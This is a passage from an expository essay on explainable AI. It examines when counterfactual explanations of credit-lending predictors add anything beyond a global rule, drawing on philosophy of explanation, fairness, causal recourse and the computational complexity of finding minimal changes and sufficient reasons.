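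Hitchcock and Woodward stress that the generality that matters is coverage of other possible states of the same object, rather than of other objects. For a predictor, the two are equivalent because its output depends only on the feature values. "Another applicant with a job and savings but no guarantor" and "this applicant, if she had savings" are the same row of the lender's table. A global explanation can therefore answer a question about one person, even though it seems to be about people in general.

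By this measure, no counterfactual about the predictor can deepen a complete rule, because the rule already holds under every change to the features in its region. But the rule doesn't cover changes to the training data. Suppose the lender's model favours applicants with guarantors because it learned from the decisions of loan officers who did the same. A complete rule includes this pattern but not its origin, much as Galileo's law leaves out the mass of the Earth. A statement about what the model would have learned from different decisions would therefore add something, but it would not be a counterfactual explanation in Wachter and colleagues' form, which changes the input and keeps the predictor fixed.

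Depth also can't depend only on the range of changes. A reader can answer exactly the same what-if questions with the lender's formula as with the eight-row table. The same would be true of a formula and a table with a million rows, but few people could learn from that table how the features matter. Franklin-Hall and Weslake make a related criticism, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They argue that Woodward's requirement always favours the most detailed explanation over more general ones. Yet a more general explanation is often more helpful. In an example from Woodward, a pigeon trained to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet object. "Because it was red" is a better explanation than "because it was scarlet", since it also covers crimson objects.

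Whether a counterfactual adds understanding depends on the form of the rule. It adds little for someone who can understand the lender's formula at a glance. But someone who has only a huge table might never notice the difference between two of its rows without a counterfactual that compares them.

### Do contrasts need a different kind of explanation?

The deduction about the lender answers the question of why the lender refused. But if Miller is right that people really ask why the lender refused *rather than* doing something else, the rule may not answer their question.

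*Explaining Explanations in AI* reports that David-Hillel Ruben doubted that all causal explanations are contrastive, and held that traditional theories could deal with the contrasts even if they were. According to Shan's *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, Ruben proposed that we explain why P happened rather than Q by explaining why P happened and why P eclipsed Q, which roughly means that P prevented Q.

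Peter Lipton replied with a medical example. Jones contracted paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Smith did not. Jones had untreated syphilis, which is necessary for paresis, and this explains why he rather than Smith became ill. But Jones's illness did nothing to protect Smith, so there was no eclipsing to explain. Lipton proposed instead that we must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q, which he called a difference.

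Lipton also argued that a contrast can be easier to explain than the plain fact. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide* one evening, but it may not explain why he went to see *Jumpers*, because it doesn't explain why he went out at all. If so, we can sometimes explain a contrast without explaining the fact itself, which Ruben's proposal doesn't allow.

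Christopher Hitchcock's way round this is to explain why P happened *given that* either P or Q did. If we assume that Lipton was going to one of the two plays, his preference is enough to explain which one he saw. Shan finds this more promising than Ruben's version but doubts that an explanation with such an assumption built in is still non-contrastive. Shan adds that reducing contrastive explanations to non-contrastive ones would not show that the non-contrastive ones are more basic, because the reduction might also work in the other direction.

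Lipton's examples have less force against a complete rule. They work because the causes he cites are not enough to produce the event. Untreated syphilis does not always lead to paresis, and a taste for contemporary plays is not enough to make someone go to one. A complete rule and an instance always determine the output. They also supply the differences Lipton asks for. If the lender refuses one applicant at (1,0,0) and approves another at (1,0,1), the two inputs differ only in the guarantor. The foil helps us find the relevant part of the rule, but it adds no fact about the predictor.

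Shan also discusses a compromise by Victor Gijsbers, who regards a contrastive explanation as one part of a full explanation that would cover every possible contrast. Shan objects that, on this view, nobody ever gives a full explanation. This objection is serious for sciences whose subject matter has no obvious limit, but less serious for the lender's predictor, because the eight-row table fully describes how the predictor's outputs depend on its inputs. Ruben's view is therefore a good guide to the information in a complete rule, while Lipton's work is more useful for deciding which part of that information to give someone.

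### Correcting a particular belief

Someone who asks why a lender refused them rarely wants to know how the lender would treat every possible applicant. *Explaining Explanations in AI* draws on Miller's review to describe everyday explanations as selective and social. People pick one or two causes out of many, leave out what the listener already believes, and adjust what they say as the conversation goes on. The paper compares simplified models of a predictor to a "do it yourself kit" that lets people answer their own what-if questions. It holds that this ability is valuable, but that giving people such a kit makes explanation harder than it needs to be.

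Asher and colleagues give a more precise account of what the listener needs. In their view, people ask for an explanation when their beliefs did not lead them to expect the outcome, and a good explanation corrects the belief responsible. That belief can fail in two ways:

- **It can be incomplete.** An applicant at (1,0,0) may think that the lender considers only jobs. She needs a counterfactual that changes a feature she had ignored, such as savings.
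- **It can be mistaken.** An applicant may know that income matters but wrongly think that €50,000 is enough. She needs a counterfactual that changes her income to a value that would have been enough.

Someone whose beliefs already predicted the refusal has no such puzzle. This partly supports the redundancy argument, since anyone who already knew the complete rule and applied it correctly would have expected the decision. But someone who receives the rule only after a surprising refusal has to find out for herself where her beliefs went wrong. If she thought that everyone with a job got a loan and nobody else did, her belief conflicts with the lender's rule in three of the eight rows. "You would have got the loan with savings" shows her one of her errors directly. With a longer rule, this would save her much more work.

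An applicant who knows the rule can also be surprised because the lender has the wrong details about her. Suppose she has savings but the lender recorded none. The rule can't reveal the mistake because it doesn't contain her record, but a counterfactual explanation in the standard form can, because its first part states the feature values the lender used. This new information doesn't conflict with the redundancy argument, which assumes that the person knows x.

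A counterfactual can therefore be useful in conversation even when the listener could have deduced it. But the narrow focus that makes it useful can also lead people to overlook other relevant factors. In *The surprising consequences of engaging in contrastive explanation*, 340 adults looked for patterns that predicted an outcome. They could predict it best by finding regularities along several dimensions, but committing to one explanatory contrast made them less likely to discover the others. Someone who thinks only about why her income was too low may likewise miss whatever else affected the decision.

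### A true counterfactual that hides a bias

Asher and colleagues describe a woman who earns €50,000 a year and whose bank refuses her a loan. The bank tells her that she would have got it with an income of €100,000. This is true and corrects her belief that her salary was high enough, but the bank doesn't mention that she would also have got the loan on her actual salary if she had been a man. Asher and colleagues therefore require a fair explanation to reveal any prejudicial factor that affects the person, as well as resolve her puzzlement about the refusal.

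If sex is one of the features, a complete rule would expose this bias, as it did for Alice in Liu and Lorini's example. The bank's rule might be to approve men who earn at least €50,000 and women who earn at least €100,000. The bias would be harder to find in a long table.

The bank could also get the convenient counterfactual without picking it by hand, by using a distance measure that counts any change of sex as larger than any change of income. Even if the bank then searched honestly for the nearest counterfactual, it would always find the one about income.

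Even a complete list of a person's minimal contrastive reasons can fail to reveal the bias. Suppose the bank requires €60,000 from men and €100,000 from women. Our applicant, who earns €50,000, would also have failed as a man, so her sex did not decide the outcome. Her only minimal contrastive reason is {income}, since a large enough income alone would have changed the decision. But a man on her salary would have needed a raise of €10,000, and she needs one of €50,000. An explanation that gives only the reasons for her refusal leaves out this difference, whereas the complete rule states both thresholds.

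Bias is harder to recognise when sex is not among the features. Asher and colleagues point out that a prejudicial factor can be *implicitly definable*, meaning that some combination of the recorded features holds for exactly the people the factor applies to. The bias is easy to spot in a rule that treats "Mrs", "Miss" and "Ms" differently from "Mr". But if the combination consists of a dozen shopping habits, most readers of the complete rule won't realise that these habits pick out women. Neither the rule nor any counterfactual deduced from it contains that fact about the applicants. An auditor who has the rule can still look for bias by applying it to a sample of people whose sex is on record and comparing how many men and women it approves.

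## What is needed besides a global explanation

We need a complete rule to deduce a counterfactual, but most of what people call global explanations don't give one. An auditor is more likely to have a list of the features that matter, a ranking of them, or a plot of average outputs. With any of these, the auditor can answer some counterfactual questions but not others.

### What partial explanations settle

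Suppose the lender publishes only its relevant-feature set, {job, savings, guarantor}. Every applicant can then deduce that owning a car, for example, would have made no difference. Bassan and colleagues proved that each feature in the set is decisive on its own for some instance, but the set doesn't identify that instance, so an applicant can't tell from it whether savings would have helped.

We can prove this with two lenders who use the same three features:

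- **Lender A** approves if (x1 and x2) or x3.
- **Lender B** approves if (x1 or x2) and x3.

Lender A, from the earlier sections, approves anyone who has either a guarantor or both a job and savings. Lender B requires a guarantor and either a job or savings. Both refuse the applicant at (1,0,0), who has only a job. Savings would move this applicant to (1,1,0), where lender A approves and lender B still refuses because there is no guarantor. The two lenders have the same relevant-feature set, so nobody can deduce from that set whether savings would change the decision.

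An importance ranking does not help here either. A simple way to score a feature's importance is to count the instances where changing that feature alone would reverse the decision.

| Feature | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Job | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Savings | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Guarantor | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

The scores are identical, so the rankings are too. Applicants can infer from a feature's score whether it was decisive for them only if the score is 0, which means that changing the feature alone never reverses a decision, or 8 of 8, which means that it always does. From any score in between, they can learn how often the feature is decisive, but not whether it was decisive in their own case.

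Many rankings use scores that are even less closely related to counterfactuals. SHAP, a popular method, divides a prediction's numerical score among the features, and analysts often average the results over many instances to get a global ranking. White and Garcez note that SHAP values do not directly give the effect of changing a feature's value. Shmueli, Martens and colleagues add in *From What Ifs to Insights* (2025) that SHAP and a related method, LIME, explain a numerical score rather than a predicted class, and so provide no counterfactual.

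A list of features can also leave out the direction of the change. US credit law requires lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons, in practice no more than four. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) reports that the official guidance allows a lender to write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. Applicants can't always guess the direction. In one of the paper's examples, a model favours people who have spent two to four years in their job over those who have stayed for five or more.

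A partial dependence plot shows how a predictor's average output varies with one feature. To draw it, an analyst sets the feature to one value in every row of a dataset, runs the predictor and averages the outputs, then repeats this for each of the feature's other values. For the eight rows of lender A's table, the share of approvals is as follows.

| Feature | Set to "no" | Set to "yes" |
|---|---|---|
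| Job | 50% | 75% |
| Savings | 50% | 75% |
| Guarantor | 25% | 100% |

We can use these figures to answer a counterfactual question about the whole group. If everyone had savings, lender A would approve 75% of them. In this small case we can also recover the rule. Everyone with a guarantor gets a loan, and so does one of the four applicants without a guarantor. Three of the four applicants with a job get a loan, but only two of those four have a guarantor, so the one approved applicant without a guarantor must have a job. By the same argument, this applicant must have savings, and is therefore (1,1,0).

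Usually the averages leave out too much for this to work. Barocas and colleagues mention that a model might count debt against people with low incomes and in favour of people with high ones. In an extreme version, the lender approves low earners only if they have no debt and high earners only if they have some, so changing the debt feature alone would reverse every decision. But if all four combinations of income and debt are equally common, the plot for debt is flat at 50%, as it would be if the lender ignored debt.

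| Global explanation | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant-feature set | Whether a feature ever matters | For whom, and in which direction |
| Importance ranking, scored by reversals | How often a feature is decisive on its own | For whom, and in which direction |
| Partial dependence plot | The average output if everyone had a given value | Most individual cases |
| Rule for some inputs, such as "a guarantor is always enough" | Every case it covers | All other cases |
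| Complete rule | The output for every instance in its region | Which counterfactual to give, and what would happen in the world |

A surrogate, a simpler model built to imitate the predictor, returns an answer for every instance, but some answers may be wrong.

### Premises that a complete rule leaves out

Even a complete rule does not pick out one counterfactual explanation. Most methods for finding one solve some version of the following problem, which White and Garcez adapt from earlier work:

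minimise cost(δ; x), subject to f(x + δ) = y′, with x + δ in P and δ in F

Here δ is the change to the instance x, y′ is the foil, P is the set of plausible inputs, and F is the set of changes someone could make. The complete rule supplies only f, so everything else has to come from other sources.

**Distance or cost.** The nearest counterfactual depends on the distance function, as it did for the law student in Wachter and colleagues' data. For a second student, with a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48, they used three distance functions to find the nearest values that would have made the prediction exactly average.

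| Distance | Grade average | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| (Original values) | 3.7 | 48.0 |
| Squared changes, unweighted | −1.6 | 45.9 |
| Squared changes, each divided by the feature's standard deviation | 3.5 | 33.1 |
| Absolute changes, each divided by the feature's median absolute deviation | 3.7 | 32.4 |

The network and the student are the same in every row. Exam scores cover a much wider range than grades, so changing the grade average by several points adds little to the unweighted distance, even if the average becomes negative, which is impossible. The other two distances correct for the difference in range, so their counterfactuals change mainly the exam score.

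Weighting features by how much they vary in the data is still somewhat arbitrary. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, one lender's data makes an extra year in a job equivalent to $5,000 of income, and a competitor's data makes it equivalent to $10,000. Suppose $8,000 more income or one more year in the job would have got an applicant a loan from either lender. The first lender would report the extra year as the nearest change, and the second would report the extra income, even if their rules were identical.

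Neither scale measures how much money, effort or time a change would take. Barocas and colleagues argue that this is a more sensible standard, but it differs from person to person. Someone who needs credit now and can easily find a better-paid job will want to hear about income. Someone who could get a raise only after six months of gruelling work might prefer to wait six months, if a longer employment record would be enough. To tailor its explanations, a lender would need to know about people's health, families and plans, which would invade their privacy. An applicant who has the complete rule can weigh these things herself without telling the lender anything.

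**Plausible inputs.** A rule learned from data returns outputs even for inputs that could never occur. In the network Wachter and colleagues studied, race could only be 0 or 1, but their first search treated it as an ordinary number and returned 0.9 for the student above. They fixed this by running the search once with each permitted value and keeping the closer result. The corrected search still returned the grade average of −1.6, so grades would have needed a limit too. Some methods go further and accept only inputs that resemble the training data, which makes the search harder.

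**Features that cannot change.** A person may have no way of reaching an input, even a plausible one. In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) distinguish three kinds of features: those that cannot change, such as race; those that can change but not by direct action, such as a credit score; and those that people can act on, such as a bank balance. Some features, such as age, can change in only one direction.

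These limits make sense when the explanation is meant as advice, but they can also hide a bias, as when the bank said that a woman needed a higher income. Barocas and colleagues warn that people may then believe the outcome was under their control. An auditor should therefore search without the limits.

Lenders choose interest rates as well as whom to approve. A complete rule covers every rate, but the borrower still has to decide which one to ask about. The outcome she asks about is called the foil. Barocas and colleagues describe a borrower who will accept only a low rate. If the lender tells her what would have got her a high-interest loan, she learns nothing about how to get the loan she wants, and may conclude that no better rate exists. The lender might even choose the foil that brings in the most profit.

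### Changing the input and changing the world

Karimi and colleagues describe a lender that approves an applicant if

salary + 5 × savings ≥ 225

with both amounts in thousands of dollars. An applicant with a salary of 75 and savings of 25 scores 75 + 125 = 200, so the lender refuses. If only the salary changes, it has to reach 100. If only the savings change, they have to reach 30.

Now suppose that each extra unit of salary adds 0.3 to savings, because people save part of what they earn. A raise of s then adds s + 5 × 0.3s = 2.5s to the score. The applicant is 25 short, so a raise of 10 is enough. At a salary of 85, savings grow to 28 and the score is 85 + 5 × 28 = 225.

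The figures of 100 and 85 are both correct because they answer different questions. The first is the salary that would have been enough for the predictor with savings still at 25. The second is the salary that would be enough in the world, given everything else that would change with it. The lender's rule gives a refusal for the input (85, 25), which scores 210, and an approval for (85, 28). But you can't tell from the rule that a raise to 85 would also bring savings to 28.

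This matters for *recourse*, which is an action in the world by which a person can obtain a different decision. To find one, Karimi and colleagues combine the predictor with a structural causal model. This is a set of equations, one for each feature, giving its value in terms of the features that influence it and a background term. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) describes the background terms as capturing the variation that the model doesn't otherwise explain. In the example, savings = 0.3 × salary + U, where U is the background term for savings. The effect of a raise then takes three steps to work out:

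1. Use the applicant's present values to find the background term: U = 25 − 0.3 × 75 = 2.5.
2. Set the feature that the applicant acts on to its new value: salary = 85.
3. Recompute the features that depend on it, with the background term unchanged: savings = 0.3 × 85 + 2.5 = 28.

The lender's rule then gives the decision for the resulting instance. Among the actions that lead to approval, the method chooses the one with the lowest cost. Karimi and colleagues measured cost by dividing each change the applicant makes by the range of that feature. By this measure, adding 5 to savings had about twice the cost of raising the salary by 10, although it led to an instance nearer to the original. The extra savings that follow from a raise don't add to the cost, because the applicant doesn't have to do anything more to get them.

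They also prove that, in general, making the changes in a counterfactual explanation leads to exactly the instance it describes only if the changed features don't influence any others. If they do, the recommended change can be too large, as with the salary of 100, or too small. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) gives an example of a change that is too small. A lender approves a loan if income exceeds spending by at least 1. An applicant with an income of 1 and spending of 0.5 is short by 0.5, so earning 0.5 more seems to be enough. But if each extra unit of income raises spending by α, the applicant needs to earn 0.5/(1 − α) more. This comes to 2.5 if α = 0.8, and no raise is enough if α is 1 or more.

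One action can also change several features. Barocas and colleagues point out that moving to a better-paid job resets a person's length of employment, so applicants who reach the suggested income this way may still be refused if the lender counts both features. They could foresee this from the complete rule, but not from an explanation that mentions only income.

Karimi and colleagues used part of a German credit dataset to see how much the causal step could matter in practice. A predictor classed a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow $1,938 over 24 months as a risky customer. In the nearest counterfactual he could act on, he was 38, so he would have had to wait six years. The causal method suggested waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. Over 50 people with unfavourable predictions, the non-causal recommendations required on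 average 39% more effort with one type of predictor and 65% more with another. However, the researchers used the same estimated causal model to choose the actions and to predict their results, so these figures show how much effort the method would save if that model were right, but don't test whether it was.

A global explanation is also not enough when the predictor forecasts something in the world instead of deciding it. *Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) adds safety-deposit boxes to the salary example. People with savings above a million take out a box at the bank, and everyone that rich qualifies for a loan. A predictor trained to forecast the bank's decisions could learn that anyone with a box gets a loan. It would then have forecast a loan for a poorer applicant if they had a box, but taking one out would not get them the loan.

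### Why the causal model is usually missing

Wachter and colleagues avoided causal models because accurate ones are difficult to build and interpret. For their diabetes predictor, such a model would have needed to capture how the number of pregnancies, age and body mass index affect one another. They also noted that people can use counterfactuals to check their records for errors. This doesn't require a causal model, because correcting a wrong entry changes nothing else about the applicant.

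Karimi and colleagues accept that the true causal model is rarely known, but reply that recommendations made without one also rest on causal assumptions, namely that features don't influence each other or that people can hold the other features fixed without effort. This is a good reply when a counterfactual serves as advice, but it doesn't apply when the counterfactual only describes the predictor.

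Causal facts about people are hard to establish, partly because only one of the possible outcomes can be observed for each person. An analyst can give a predictor the same application with two different salaries and compare the outputs, but an applicant either gets the raise or doesn't. As Shmueli and colleagues explain, research on causal effects therefore works mostly with averages over groups, whereas a counterfactual explanation concerns one individual.

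Observational data may not even reveal which feature influences which. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) describes a mortgage applicant whose savings and debt are related. The data fit equally well whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The easiest action under each assumption fails under the other, but a slightly harder one that changes both savings and debt works under both.

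Li and colleagues looked for actions that would get a person a different decision under every causal graph, or pattern of influences, that fitted the data. In a simulation with 20 variables and 1,000 people, they found such an action for 341 people, and it worked for 251 of them (74%). When they required success under only a specified share of the graphs, they could advise 436 people, but the advice worked for only 184 (42%).

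Experiments don't always settle the matter either. Plečko and colleagues describe a yes/no action and a score that must reach 1 for approval. Without the action, a person's score is a background term U, which is distributed symmetrically around zero. In one causal model the action changes the score to 1 + U, and in another to 1 − U. Both models produce the same distribution of scores among people who take the action, so no experiment that compares groups can distinguish them. But for someone whose current score is 0.5, the first model predicts 1.5 and an approval, and the second predicts 0.5 and a refusal. The analyst can know the predictor's rule exactly and still be unable to say whether the action would help this person.

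*Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, by Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, uses probabilities to address this uncertainty. According to Plečko and colleagues, it offers two methods. One assumes that background terms are added to the other influences, which rules out cases like 1 − U. The other assumes less but does not fit the recommendation to all of the person's features. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) presents a new method that still assumes access to a structural causal model.

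Even someone who knows the correct causal model might not be able to tell whether an action will work, because circumstances change between attempts. In another example from Plečko and colleagues, a student's exam score depends on ability, stress, sleep and whether the student attends office hours. A student who skipped office hours scored 0 and needed 1 to pass. Attending would have added 1, so the student would have passed if everything else had stayed the same. On a second attempt, ability stays the same but stress and sleep vary again. Given what the examiner can observe, a student who now attends has only a 50% chance of passing.

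The predictor may also change. Barocas and colleagues note that lenders routinely retrain their credit models, so an applicant may meet the stated conditions and find that the rule has changed. They mention Wachter and colleagues' proposal that the law treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise the lender must honour even if the model has changed.

People can still use a complete rule to plan. The applicant with a salary of 75 may have a fairly good idea of how much of a raise she would save, probably better than the lender's. She can estimate all her features after the raise, enter them into the rule, and read off the decision. She can see from the rule which features to estimate, but she has to supply the estimates herself.

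### Changes inside the model

So far the changes have been to inputs or to the people they describe, but an engineer may ask what would happen if part of the model itself changed. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes what a system predicts from how it arrives at the prediction, and warns that examples of inputs and outputs may not be enough to show how it does so.

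Their notion of "how" includes the cues that a model relies on, and a complete rule can settle some questions about them. For example, a classifier might recognise cars partly by the highway in the background. If every car in the data is on a highway, the data can't show whether the classifier uses this cue, but a complete rule can, because it also covers pictures of the same cars in a field.

But a complete rule doesn't determine what the model's internal parts do. Suppose two models both compute lender A's rule, and each contains a unit that switches on exactly when the applicant has a job and savings. The first model approves if the unit is on or the applicant has a guarantor. The second looks up the decision in the eight-row table and never uses its unit. Both models give the same decision on every input, and their units switch on for the same inputs. But if an engineer forces the unit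 on while each model processes the applicant at (1,0,0), the first model approves and the second still refuses.

Both models follow the same complete rule, so knowing the rule is not enough to predict this difference. An engineer who wants to delete the unit has to inspect or test the model itself, because deleting it would leave the second model's decisions unchanged, while the first would start refusing applicants with a job and savings but no guarantor.

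## What it costs to compute the answers

A neural network's weights are a complete rule, because they determine the output for every input. Anyone who has them can find the output for an altered application by running the network once. But finding the *smallest* alteration that would reverse a refusal may require trying a huge number of inputs. With 60 yes/no features there are 2⁶⁰ possible inputs, and a computer that tested a billion a second would need more than 36 years to try them all. Cleverer methods work well on many networks, but no known method is fast on all of them.

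A global explanation makes counterfactuals redundant only for people who can deduce them from it. Someone who has a network's weights can still learn something from a counterfactual, even though the weights already entail it.

### Four classes of problem

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a problem by how fast the running time grows with the size of the input, here the model and the instance together. Four classes of problem matter for explanations.

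| Class | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | Problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as n² or n³ | What does the network return for this applicant? |
| NP | Yes/no questions where a computer can check a proof of "yes" in polynomial time | Can changing at most two features reverse this refusal? |
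| coNP | Yes/no questions where a computer can check a proof of "no" in polynomial time | Do this applicant's savings and guarantor answers guarantee the refusal? |
| Σ₂ᴾ, at the second level of the "polynomial hierarchy" | Questions of the form "is there an A such that, for every B, ...?" | Is there a set of at most two features whose values guarantee the refusal? |

An altered application that gets approved proves a "yes" to the NP question, and we can check it by running the network. An approved applicant with the same savings and guarantor answers proves a "no" to the coNP question. The Σ₂ᴾ question is harder still, because even if someone names two features, checking that they guarantee the refusal is itself a coNP question.

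A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and a computer can translate every other problem in the class into it in polynomial time. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give fast methods for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

If a lender says that savings would have reversed the decision, an applicant can check this by running the network once. Checking the further claim that no smaller change would have worked is a coNP problem, because the applicant has to rule out every smaller change.

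### The smallest change that reverses a decision

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied how hard it is to tell whether changing at most *k* yes/no features can reverse a model's output. They proved that the problem can be solved in polynomial time for linear models and for free binary decision diagrams, which are decision trees whose branches may rejoin. They also proved that it is NP-complete for ReLU networks, which are neural networks whose hidden units each compute a weighted sum and output that sum, or zero if it is negative.

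**Decision trees.** Suppose the lender's tree first tests for a job. Applicants with a job go on to a savings test, which approves those with savings and sends the rest to a guarantor test. Applicants without a job go straight to a guarantor test of their own. The algorithm works upwards from the leaves:

1. Label each leaf 0 if it gives the desired decision and ∞ if it does not.
2. At each test, take the labels at the ends of the "yes" and "no" branches, and add 1 to the label on the branch that the applicant would not follow.
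3. Label the test with the smaller of the two results.

The label on the top test is the smallest number of changes. Here is the calculation for the refused applicant at (1,0,0) and for an approved applicant at (1,1,1) who wants to know how secure the approval is.

| Test | (1,0,0): changes to get approval | (1,1,1): changes to get a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantor (both tests) | no: ∞; yes: 1 + 0; label **1** | no: 1 + 0; yes: ∞; label **1** |
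| Savings | no: 1; yes: 1 + 0; label **1** | no: 1 + 1; yes: ∞; label **2** |
| Job | no: 1 + 1; yes: 1; label **1** | no: 1 + 1; yes: 2; label **2** |

One change is enough for (1,0,0), and there is a tie at the savings test because either savings or a guarantor would do. The approval at (1,1,1) would survive any single change. The algorithm handles each test once, so its running time is proportional to the size of the tree. It requires that no path test the same feature twice. Otherwise it might use a path on which an applicant must have savings at one test and lack them at the next.

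**Linear models.** Suppose another lender awards 3 points for a job, 2 for savings, 2 for a guarantor and 1 for an existing account, and approves anyone with at least 5 points. An applicant at (0,0,0,1) has only the account, which gives 1 point, and closing it would lose that point. The greedy method makes the changes with the largest gains first. Getting a job raises the score to 4, which is too low, and adding savings raises it to 6, so the applicant needs two changes.

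This works because each change adds the same number of points whatever else changes, so no pair can add more than the two changes with the largest gains. The method finds the smallest number of changes needed, but not every set of that size that would be enough. A job and a guarantor would also be enough, and so would savings and a guarantor.

The greedy method also depends on every change counting equally. *Even-if Explanations* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2024) studies semifactuals, which describe the largest change that leaves a decision the same. For example, the applicant at (1,1,1) would have got the loan even without a job or savings. The complexity results match those for counterfactuals, and for linear models the task is a version of the knapsack problem, in which someone packs the most valuable load under a weight limit. This version is easy only because all the items have the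 same value. If some changes take more effort than others, finding the counterfactual that takes the least total effort for a linear model is a general knapsack problem too. It is therefore NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

**Neural networks.** The proof that the smallest change is hard to find for neural networks uses a simple kind of rule. Suppose a lender has a list of pairs of documents and approves any application that includes at least one document from every pair. If the pairs are A–B, B–C, C–D and D–E, an applicant with no documents needs only B and D. Finding the fewest documents for any such list is the vertex-cover problem, which is NP-complete. Barceló and colleagues show how to turn any such list into a ReLU network in polynomial time. A unit that computes max(0, 1 − x) acts as "not", one that computes max(0, x + y − 1) acts as "and", and "or" can be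 built from these. A fast way to find the smallest change for every ReLU network would therefore solve every vertex-cover problem quickly.

This lender's rule fits in one sentence and a list, and an applicant could check any application against it by hand. A rule can therefore be complete, short and readable, and the nearest counterfactual can still be too hard to compute. Making a network's rule easier to read would not always solve this problem.

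Finding *some* counterfactual is easy here, since submitting every document always works. For other networks, even that can be hard. A ReLU network can encode any logical formula, so deciding whether it approves at least one input amounts to deciding whether the formula can be true, which is also NP-complete. Finding a counterfactual that is nearly as close as the nearest one can also be hard. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) proves this for ReLU networks, for models that add up the outputs of many trees, and for classifiers that copy the labels of the most similar training examples.

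Barceló and colleagues also compared the models on other questions.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear models | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses the output? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| How many inputs with these values get approval? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

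The class #P contains counting problems, and its hardest members are probably harder than anything in Σ₂ᴾ. Networks are never the easiest model in this table, but neither trees nor linear models are easier than the other on every question. The percentages in lender A's partial dependence plot were counts of the kind in the last row. With many features, an exact count over all inputs could be infeasible even for a points system, which is one reason to average over a dataset instead. Linear models also allow a fast approximation of the count.

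### Many sufficient reasons, one relevant-feature set

One instance can have a huge number of minimal sufficient reasons. Suppose a lender approves anyone who meets at least 10 of 20 criteria. If an applicant meets all 20, any 10 of them form a minimal sufficient reason, so that one approval has 184,756 such reasons. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan and colleagues prove that the number can grow in proportion to 2ⁿ/√n, where n is the number of features.

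Finding *a* minimal sufficient reason is much easier than finding the smallest one. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) explains that the number of checks need only grow linearly with the number of features, because fixing more features can never undo a guarantee. We can simply release the features one at a time, as in the construction of conjunctive counterfactuals. At (1,1,1), releasing the guarantor first leaves "job and savings". Releasing the job first, then savings, leaves "guarantor". Both are minimal, but only "guarantor" is the smallest, and with more features we might have to try a great many orders to find the smallest reason.

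The relevant-feature set does not have this problem, because there is only one. If two sets of features, S and T, each determine the output for every input, then the features they share also determine it. For any two inputs x and z that agree on the shared features, there is a third input that matches x on S and z on T. It has the same output as x because S determines the output, and the same output as z because T does, so x and z have the same output. There can't be two different minimal sets, because their overlap would also determine the output and would be smaller than at least one of them.

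The proof assumes that every combination of feature values is a possible input. If two features always had the same value in practice, either could replace the other, and there could be two minimal sets.

There is only one relevant-feature set, so releasing features one at a time, in any order, finds it. Bassan and colleagues compare the difficulty of finding the smallest sufficient reason for one instance with that of finding the smallest set that is sufficient for all instances.

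| Model | One instance (local) | All instances (global) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | NP-complete | P |
| Linear models | P | coNP-complete |
| ReLU networks | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | coNP-complete |

For decision trees, the local problem is hard because there may be exponentially many minimal reasons to compare. The global problem has a single answer, and we can test each feature by comparing pairs of leaves. To see whether the lender's tree needs the job feature, we look for an approving path and a refusing path that don't conflict on savings or the guarantor. "Job and savings" leads to approval, and "no job and no guarantor" leads to refusal. An applicant at (1,1,0) follows the approving path and one at (0,1,0) follows the refusing path, so the job feature belongs to the set.

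For **linear models**, the global problem is harder than the local one. In the points system, the applicant at (0,0,0,1) has 1 point, and we can find a smallest sufficient reason for the refusal by fixing the values that keep the score down most. Nobody without a job or savings can score more than 3, so those two values are enough. To find out whether the account *ever* matters, we have to check whether the other features can add up to exactly 4 points. Savings and a guarantor do, so it matters. If savings and a guarantor were worth 3 points each, like the job, the other features could only total 0, 3, 6 or 9. The account would then never change a decision, even though it would still earn a point.

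Deciding whether some numbers in a list add up to a given total is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. A person can therefore know every weight in a linear model and still be unable to work out which features make a difference. This difficulty arises only when the weights have many digits. If they are small whole numbers, a computer can list all the possible totals.

For ReLU networks, the local problem is hard because there can be exponentially many sets to consider, and checking even one is coNP-complete. The relevant-feature set is unique, so finding it doesn't require a search through sets. A network verifier can find it with about one check per feature, though each check may be slow.

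These differences matter to an auditor who suspects that a lender's decision tree uses applicants' sex. The auditor can find out in polynomial time whether sex ever affects a decision. Finding out whether it appears in any minimal sufficient reason for one woman's refusal is much harder, because ruling it out is coNP-complete. But if sex is a yes/no feature, the auditor needs only one run of the model to check whether changing it alone would have reversed her refusal, even if the model is a neural network.

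These results don't show that a complete rule is easier to compute than a counterfactual. The "global" column is about computing a list of relevant features, and lenders A and B had the same list but different rules. We can compute this list for a decision tree in polynomial time, but the tree is already a complete rule. For a network, we already have the weights, and knowing which features matter would not give us the nearest counterfactual. How long a usable complete rule has to be is a separate question from how hard these lists are to compute.

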